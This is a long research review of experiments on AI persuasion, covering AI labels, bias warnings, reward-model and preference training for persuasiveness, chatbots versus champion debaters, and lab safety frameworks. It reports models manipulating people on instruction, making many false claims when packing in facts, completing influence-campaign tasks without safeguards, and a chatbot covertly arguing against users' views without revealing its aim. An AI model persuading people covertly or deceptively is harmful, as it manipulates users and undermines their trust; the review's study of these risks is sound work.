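Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. The researchers told some of them that an "expert AI model" had generated it, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

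Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the expert label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. Older participants, however, moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the expert label.

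The average change of 9.74 points that Gallegos and colleagues found is not directly comparable with the treatment effects in other studies, because their study had no control group. It compares the same people's answers before and after reading, and some of them may have changed their answers to please the researchers. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views. They recruited the participants in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

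Other studies disagree about how labelling a message as AI-written affects its persuasiveness. Stanford University describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read a message that went against their views. They were more open to it if they thought it came from AI, which they saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that labels can make AI-written arguments less persuasive.

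The evidence on labels is clearer for images than for text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image often persuades people by appearing to show that something happened, and a label gives them reason to doubt that it did. But readers can still judge an argument on its merits when they know that an AI wrote it.

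### Warnings of political bias

A warning about political bias has a clearer effect than a plain AI label. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first received a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

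Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The strongest warning cut that effect by 28 per cent, to 0.86 points, so most of it remained. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were not simply ignoring the warning.

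In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, a 28 per cent reduction would have been about 2.7 points. Given the margin of error, the results don't rule out a gap that large between the AI label and the expert label, but they do rule one out between the AI label and no label. That last comparison is limited, though, because 31 per cent of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

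Readers can't tell from a plain AI label which side the author is on, as they often can from a politician's name, and most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. That could change as politicians take sides over AI. President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", for instance, and AI companies and their executives now make large campaign donations. If people come to associate a model with one party, naming it in a byline could have the same effect as naming a politician from that party.

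An AI-written column published under a human name carries no AI label or warning, and readers judge it partly by what they think of the named author. They may still suspect that an AI wrote it, but they are bad at telling AI writing from human writing. In Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment in late 2023, 22 per cent of people who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, compared with 25 per cent of people who read only messages by human consultants.

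### The missing test against columnists

No published experiment appears to have compared full-length AI-written op-eds with op-eds by professional columnists. The closest evidence comes from consultants' messages of under 200 words and propaganda articles of up to 308 words. Neither shows how well a model would perform in an 800-word piece, which gives readers more chances to notice a weak point or get bored.

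A proper test would ask columnists and a model to write on the same subjects at the same length, and print their work under the same bylines. Each would have to write many columns, because individual columns vary so much that one by a weak writer could beat one by a better writer by luck.

The experiment would not need to be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups of readers, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about

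2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group.

That comes to 3,140 readers, fewer than in the Cato study's online experiment, though allowing for variation between columns would raise the number. Recruiting the writers might be harder than recruiting the readers. Most of the consultants whom Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues approached would take part only anonymously, and well-known columnists have more to lose if an AI publicly outperforms them.

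*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found signs of AI use in fewer than 0.5 per cent of articles by veteran opinion columnists. Most of the opinion writers who used it were occasional contributors, and use was highest among political figures, executives and scientists. For these contributors, the relevant comparison is between their own draft and one that AI has written or improved, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Some already pay ghost-writers, however, and AI may not make a professional's draft any more persuasive.

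## Training models to be more persuasive

Developers could train a model by rewarding it for changing people's minds, instead of relying on general-purpose models. Researchers have tested this training on a large scale in conversations, and in at least one experiment with short written texts.

### Imitation, scoring and comparison

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as arguments that changed readers' minds. For each word in an example, the training procedure applies a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The penalty is 1.6 for a probability of 20 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent. Reducing the total penalty makes the model's writing more like the examples. But the examples don't show why an argument worked,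 so the model also learns to imitate parts that may not have helped, such as a weak joke.

Reward modelling uses a second model as a stand-in for readers. Researchers train it on texts paired with measured changes of opinion, until it can predict roughly how persuasive a new text will be. The writing model then produces several drafts, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best one. This avoids the cost of testing every draft on hundreds of people. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, choosing the best-scoring of 12 gives an average gain of

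gain = 1.63 × *r* × SD of the drafts' effects

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual effects. If the drafts' effects have an SD of 3 points and *r* is 0.4, the gain is about 2 points. Perfect predictions would raise it to 4.9. If the drafts were nearly identical, even perfect predictions would gain almost nothing.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which persuaded readers more than the other. Training makes the stronger argument more likely and the weaker one less likely, compared with the model as it was before. It works on this quantity:

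margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the stronger argument) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the weaker one)

If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the margin is ln(2) − ln(0.5) = 1.39. One variant, identity preference optimisation, aims for a fixed margin instead of the largest possible one, which helps stop the model drifting too far from how it wrote before.

### A large test in conversation

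*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared these methods with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position in conversations of up to ten turns, lasting nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports its effects in "percentage points", meaning points on this scale.

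For the imitation method, the researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They trained the reward model on another 56,283 conversations and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The table shows how much each change added to a conversation's effect.

| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.32 |
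| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |

The abstract of Hackenburg and colleagues' study reports gains in persuasiveness of up to 51 per cent from post-training and 27 per cent from prompting, meaning the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The 27 per cent is the increase from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6 with an instruction to use information. The 51 per cent appears to come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model (one whose parameters anyone can download and adjust). A preprint of the study reports that reward modelling raised this model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched the effect of the August 2024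 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained much less from reward modelling. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for choosing between them to matter much, as the formula above would predict. They also think reward modelling could achieve more than it did in their study, because it chose only between replies written under the same instructions.

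Ordinary product training can also change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times the computing power used for the largest current ones would add only 3.2 points. A company that trains its chatbot to be more useful or engaging could therefore make it considerably more persuasive without intending to.

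As in the earlier tests of tailored messages, personalisation made little difference, even when the researchers trained models on people's age, politics and stated reasons for their opinions.

### More facts, and more false ones

The researchers gave the models eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the other person's moral values, and to use "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and shared experience. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

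Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all the versions they tested.

That is a correlation, and an instruction to use facts may change more than the number of facts. The number of claims also doesn't explain every gain. Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the method gained, or 15 per cent. The reward model must have selected replies mostly for something else, perhaps better facts or a more relevant answer.

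Packing in facts also made the models less accurate. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. If we take 25 and 10 as round numbers, the information instruction led to about twice as many true claims per conversation (15.5 against 7.8) and over four times as many false ones (9.5 against 2.2). An AI model rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller set.

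The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of asking for so many facts. Still, the researchers estimate that a system combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16 per cent for the average version they tested.

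The results should carry over only partly to op-eds. They fit Coppock and colleagues' view that the lasting half of an op-ed's effect comes from information, and an 800-word column has room for plenty of facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's potential advantage over the best human persuaders to how quickly it can produce facts during a conversation. A columnist doesn't need that speed, because a human writer with a week to do research can also fill a column with evidence and have an assistant check it.

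False claims are also riskier in print. A chatbot's error usually reaches one person, who may never check it. An op-ed with nine false statements has to get past an editor, and then thousands of readers, some of them experts on the other side, could spot the errors. A correction could lose the author more support than the extra facts had won. An influence campaign that publishes on its own website has no editor to get past, so it can use the less accurate method more freely.

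### Training on written arguments

I found only one experiment that trained models for persuasion and then tested them on people with fixed texts, and it is much smaller. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Participants rated their agreement with statements on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, before and after reading a text on each. They were asked to spend at least 45 seconds on each text, enough time to read about 180 words.

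Three groups each read texts by a different version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had trained the first version on pages from conspiracy websites. The second had the same training, plus supervised fine-tuning on arguments from a dataset that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2024. The third had all of this training, plus preference optimisation on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. A fourth group read texts by GPT-4. The texts for all four groups were adapted to the reader's age, politics and values. The control group read only a sentence stating the claim, such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

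| Text | Average change in agreement | Change beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement (control) | 0.056 | – |
| Llama, conspiracy training only | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Llama, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Llama, plus preference optimisation | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) The control group's answers also moved slightly towards the claims, perhaps because people had just seen them stated again. Subtracting that change leaves a gain of 0.122 for the model trained on persuasive arguments and 0.046 for the version before it. The ratio of about 2.6 is very uncertain because the smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.09.

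Dalmiere and colleagues report the benefit of the persuasive training as *d* = 0.30, or 0.30 standard deviations. They divided by the spread of people's changes in opinion, averaged over ten issues, rather than by the spread of the opinions themselves. The spread of changes is normally much smaller, which makes the result look larger, so it isn't comparable with the Cato op-eds' 0.52 SD. They don't give the range of their agreement scale, but if it ran from 1 to 5, as their scale for political orientation did, the gain of 0.122 would be about 3 points out of 100. That is close to what Bai and colleagues found for messages by GPT-3, which had no training in persuasion.

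Imitation worked here but not in the *Science* study, perhaps because the models started with different abilities. The models in the *Science* study could already converse competently before they were trained on successful conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so examples of ordinary arguments may only have improved its prose. Their paper describes no attempt to select the more persuasive arguments for this stage, so the model may have learned the form of an argument without learning what makes one persuasive.

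Preference optimisation was the only stage that used readers' reactions, and it added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03). But the margin of error is consistent with a gain of up to 0.06, half the combined gain from the earlier stages. The researchers point out that the preference pairs came from arguments the model had already been trained on, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

GPT-4's failure to beat a single sentence is hard to believe as a general result. Its messages did better than political consultants' in Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment and had a clear effect in several others. The paper also seems to contain a mistake, because a supplementary analysis puts GPT-4 ahead of the control group by 0.127 at a typical starting opinion, which doesn't fit with averages of 0.055 and 0.056.

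Other limits make the experiment weak evidence about op-eds. The model had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and a better one might gain less from such training because it already argues competently. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight, though they say they fixed their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. They measured opinions only immediately after each text, so nobody knows whether the extra persuasion lasted even a day. The experiment suggests that training can improve short texts by a weak model, but it doesn't show that training can make a good model more persuasive than a good columnist.

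### What a model could learn from when writing books

All these methods require data on which texts changed people's minds. Researchers can collect it almost immediately after a nine-minute conversation. For an op-ed, they can pay people to read for a few minutes and answer a question, but for a book they might have to wait weeks for the answer.

Detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between two drafts takes about 3,140 readers, as calculated earlier. The costs below assume that each reads 240 words a minute and earns $12 an hour.

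| | Op-ed (800 words) | Book (90,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per person | 3.3 minutes | 6.25 hours |
| Total reading time | 174 hours | 19,625 hours |
| Payment to readers | $2,100 | $235,500 |

A reward model can learn from many noisy results, so it doesn't need such a precise answer about any one text. But the results have to cover many different texts. The 56,283 conversations in the *Science* study were all different, whereas a reward model trained on 56,283 readings of one book would learn about only that book. On the same assumptions, that many readings of many different books would cost about $4.2 million. A government or a large AI company could afford it, but the results would take months and some readers might skip chapters.

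Even then, researchers would have only one measurement for a 300-page book. If readers' opinions moved by five points, researchers could not tell whether the opening story or the statistics in chapter nine had moved them. The reward model in the *Science* study could predict the effect of each turn in a conversation, which made it much easier to identify a good reply. Researchers could question readers after every chapter, but repeated questions might make people read differently or give the answers they think the researchers want.

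The timing of the survey also affects what a model learns. In the Pennsylvania study, most of the book's effects had disappeared a year later, so a model rewarded for the students' first answers would have learned to produce effects that fade. Rewarding it for lasting effects would mean waiting another year for each round of feedback.

Sales figures are quicker and cheaper to collect than measurements of opinion change, but a famous author, a good cover or a television interview can sell a book that changes nobody's mind. A model trained to maximise sales could learn to flatter readers who already agree with the book. The resulting bestseller might have less effect on public opinion than a slow-selling book that a few thousand undecided people finished.

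Researchers have already trained models on a similar measure of popularity. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project by Singh and colleagues that collected 1.57 million pairs of promotional tweets. The two tweets in each pair came from the same author and said much the same thing at about the same time, but one had received far more likes. Comparing them removes the effect of the author's fame, although a like doesn't show that a reader changed their mind. There is no comparable data for books, because publishers don't release two versions of the same book to see which sells better.

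Training with simulated readers would avoid the wait for human responses. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned by trial and error to persuade another language model. It became more persuasive to that model and to two others that weren't used in training, but it remained less persuasive than the leading models. The experiment measured its effect on other models, not on people, so this kind of training may not make a model more persuasive to human readers.

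The usual simulations of people don't change their opinions the way real people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones during a conversation. Language models that were only told to play a person scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulation that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81, so better simulations may be possible, at least for conversations. To check a simulated reader of whole books, researchers would first need data on how real readers' opinions change from chapter to chapter.

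For now, the practical approach would be to train a model on op-eds or single chapters and have it write a book in that style. This training would not account for any persuasiveness a book gains from its length.

### What the laboratories test and forbid

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks in new models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how its models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

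Under the new criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. A slow change of opinion through columns and books is not instantaneous, and it may not be "net new", since people were writing persuasive books long before AI. Opponents can usually publish a reply, so the harm may also be reversible. These are reasonable grounds for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons. But slow changes are easy to miss, and if nobody measures a model's persuasiveness before release, an increase like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o may go unnoticed.

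The subject returned in 2026, partly because of new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet requirements in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm and loss of control over AI. The definition covers election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike the other three risks, harmful manipulation has no tiers describing how capable a model must be to cause concern. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release.

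That kind of monitoring could catch an account that requests 500 articles under invented names. It is much less likely to catch a single op-ed, because the request looks like ordinary writing help and OpenAI can't see where the customer publishes the result.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the threshold doesn't obviously cover someone reading an AI-written newspaper column. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

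*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that Google ran with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India to develop its tests. Researchers told models to manipulate participants, then recorded how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics worked. Success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success in another, such as health. If the same holds for politics, a lab can't assume that a model that fails to persuade people to make a bad investment will also fail to change their votes.

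A model's willingness to persuade is different from its skill at persuading. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions, including ones meant to radicalise people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Refusals on extreme topics are weak evidence of how models handle legitimate political requests, such as arguing for lower taxes or more immigration.

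Anthropic's rules similarly restrict deception, not persuasive skill. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) prohibits deceptive political campaigns and fake content meant to influence politics, but describes creating campaign content as a legitimate use of Claude. A politician could therefore ask Claude for the most persuasive honest op-ed it can write and publish it under their own name, but asking for the same text under the name of an invented nurse would break the rules.

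Anthropic also tests whether its models can run an influence campaign from start to finish without human help. The models it tested in early 2026 refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half without them. Anthropic reports that a version of the later Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range linked to the company's second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. But the test appears to have become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and because it relies on simulations, a high score doesn't establish that real people would change their minds.

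Some misuse gets past the safeguards at first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Companies can close accounts on their own services, but they have no such control over open models, which people can run on their own computers. The small Llama model that reward modelling made as persuasive as GPT-4o was an open model.

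## Chatbots against champion debaters, and what a printed page lacks

General-purpose chatbots with no special training in persuasion can out-persuade expert humans in typed conversation. The best evidence comes from four preregistered experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, in which people and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. Whether the result carries over to books and op-eds depends on why the chatbots were more persuasive.

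### The opponents and the AI's lead

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or returning the Parthenon Marbles, on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then matched each of them with a person or an AI model for a text chat, typically lasting 14 minutes, and they rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study.

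To find strong opponents, the researchers held a three-week tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and did about eight hours of paid research each. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

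| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. The same kind of comparison puts the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points.)

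The AI moved people by about 13 points, and the uncoached debaters had roughly two thirds of that effect. The AI led on all ten policies. The most persuasive individual was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. Each person held too few conversations for a precise estimate, so the researchers adjusted individual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 such scores if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

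The AI's lead was larger among people who initially favoured the policy less. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. People who choose to read a political column probably know more about its subject than the average survey participant, and many already agree with the author, so an AI columnist's lead over a human one might be near the lower end of that range.

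### Coaching, and an AI slowed to human speed

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which is not statistically significant.

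The 54 per cent increase was 1.6 extra claims, from about 3 to about 4.6. The AI made about 37. It wrote 294 words per reply and started almost instantly, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested a slowed-down AI, limiting its messages to about 51 words on average and delaying each one by about 92 seconds. This AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (margin of error −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation. Participants rated its arguments as weaker than the unrestricted AI's and felt they had learned less, but found it more human.

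The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from supplying more information in the same time. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted the size of the effect. But the quantity of information can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose more relevant facts or used each one more effectively. The restrictions also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. In print, only length could matter, since readers never wait for the author to type.

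### Small donations and fading opinions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers by 6.4p, so the AI was nearly three times as effective. In the paper's November 2026 revision, the increases are 21.3p and 6.6p, which makes the AI more than three times as effective.

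On the original figures, a thousand conversations would bring in an extra £172 with the AI and £64 with the canvassers. The participants were also giving away money that the researchers had only just promised them. Someone who gives up 17p of a bonus might still refuse to donate £10 a month from their own account. Canvassers usually speak to people, so having to type may have put them at a disadvantage.

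Facts that change opinions may not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no significant relationship between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as whether people signed a petition. In the charity experiment, the AI instead used concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

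In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, typically 10 months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about 5 months after it in the others. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead from about 5.6 points to about 1.5. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is too large to dismiss.

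### Campaign adverts and elections

Chatbots changed opinions more than campaign adverts did in Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on 19,145 people in 2025. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert, but that advert figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. Telling the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

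Voters' opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish national elections of 2024 and 2025. The effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts. According to a referee's report in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the American effects were about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and a third of that remained after a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

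### Conversation compared with a short text

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether conversation is more persuasive than text. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model.

| | Effect of reading the message (points) | Extra effect of conversation (points) | Total effect of conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
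| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 10.5 |

The paper reports conversation as 41 per cent more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5. (The published figures for GPT-4o give 48 per cent, not 41, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The short text did well for the time it takes to read. It had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation in about a tenth of the time, since 200 words take 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and the study's conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An 800-word op-ed might close some of the gap, but the study didn't test one. The effect of conversation wasn't unusually lasting either. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, compared with about half for the Cato op-eds, though the two studies covered different issues and people.

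In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers expressing political opinions in class. Some people read a single message, while others had a six-turn conversation. Every version moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were large enough to detect a 2-point difference between versions.

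The two studies may disagree because they controlled different things. Argyle and colleagues checked that their messages and conversations made similar arguments of similar quality. In the *Science* study, a conversation gave the model several more chances to add material. If conversation is more persuasive because of that extra material, its advantage should shrink when the arguments are the same, as it did for Argyle and colleagues. But *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) gave people the same information about recycling and public transport as an essay or in a chat, and those who chatted were more likely to report that the subject had become more important to them. This evidence is weaker because people judged their own change of mind afterwards.

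### What a conversation can do that a page can't

A chatbot can answer a particular person's objection, whereas an author has to guess it. If someone supports assisted dying in principle but fears that disabled people would feel pressure to choose it, a chatbot can go straight to the safeguards. An op-ed has room to answer only a few objections, and although a book can answer many more, readers have to get through the replies to other people's objections to reach the one that matters to them.

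It isn't clear how much it helps to answer each person's objections. In Chen, Kalla and Le's conversations, people moved less when the chatbot put more effort into rebutting them. That may be because chatbots argue most with people who are resisting anyway, so the result doesn't show that rebuttals backfire. If most readers share a few common objections, a careful author can answer those in advance and lose little by not hearing from each reader.

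Conversation may also hold people's attention better. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average. People usually have to read at least some of a message to reply to it, whereas they can skim a column or leave a book unfinished, as many of the Pennsylvania students did with *The Omnivore's Dilemma*. But the participants had already agreed to take a paid survey, so their staying doesn't show that people would start a political conversation in ordinary life.

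The remaining explanation is that a conversation delivers more facts. This explanation matters most for comparing AI and human authors, because a printed text can contain as many facts as its author has time to collect.

### Whether the AI's lead would survive in print

The experts in the debating experiments worked under restrictions that authors don't face. They couldn't paste in prepared text, a rule meant to stop them using AI, and they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions may have slowed the human persuaders. An author can spend months writing, and the reader can then read the result without waiting. The coached debaters tied with an AI that wrote at their speed and length, so a skilled author with plenty of time should come much closer to an AI in print than the debaters did in conversation.

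That is an inference, which researchers could test by giving champion debaters a few weeks to write an essay and comparing it with an AI's essay of the same length. The nearest evidence is the earlier experiment in which GPT-4 slightly outperformed political consultants writing at the same length, though only on right-wing positions. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models that beat the debaters.

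Much of the conversation's effect might still survive in print if people were persuaded mainly by the facts, since the conversation would then be not very different from a long article delivered in instalments. At 294 words per reply, the AI wrote about 2,000 words over seven turns and made about 37 factual claims, or roughly one every 55 words. At that rate, an 800-word op-ed would contain about 15 claims, and a 2,000-word essay would contain all 37.

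This argument gives good reason to think that fact-filled writing can be persuasive, but weaker reason to think that AI would write it better than people. A human author can also put 37 facts in a 2,000-word essay. AI would keep an advantage when the human has little time, such as when a politician wants to publish a reply the morning after a speech. It would have less of an advantage over someone who has spent two years on a book.

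Adding more facts also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the debating experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much as going from 20 to 40. A 90,000-word book at the AI's density would contain more than 1,600 claims, so a few hundred more would probably add little, even if readers noticed them.

Readers may also already know and trust an author. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience knows. A columnist with a loyal following has that trust, though an AI ghost-writing under the columnist's name could benefit from it too.

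People who only watch an argument are more like newspaper readers, because they can't raise their own objections. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 per cent of the debates and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. Newer models might do better. The raters judged who argued better, so the result doesn't show whose arguments would have changed their minds.

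## An eight-week field experiment and the problem of getting attention

Participants in the debating experiments had agreed to spend 15 minutes arguing about politics. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe, so an AI meant to persuade them must wait for a chance to do so or create one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can persuade people by waiting for such chances. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, had also worked on both of Chen's studies of AI persuasion.

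### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a custom chatbot that, without revealing its aim, argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

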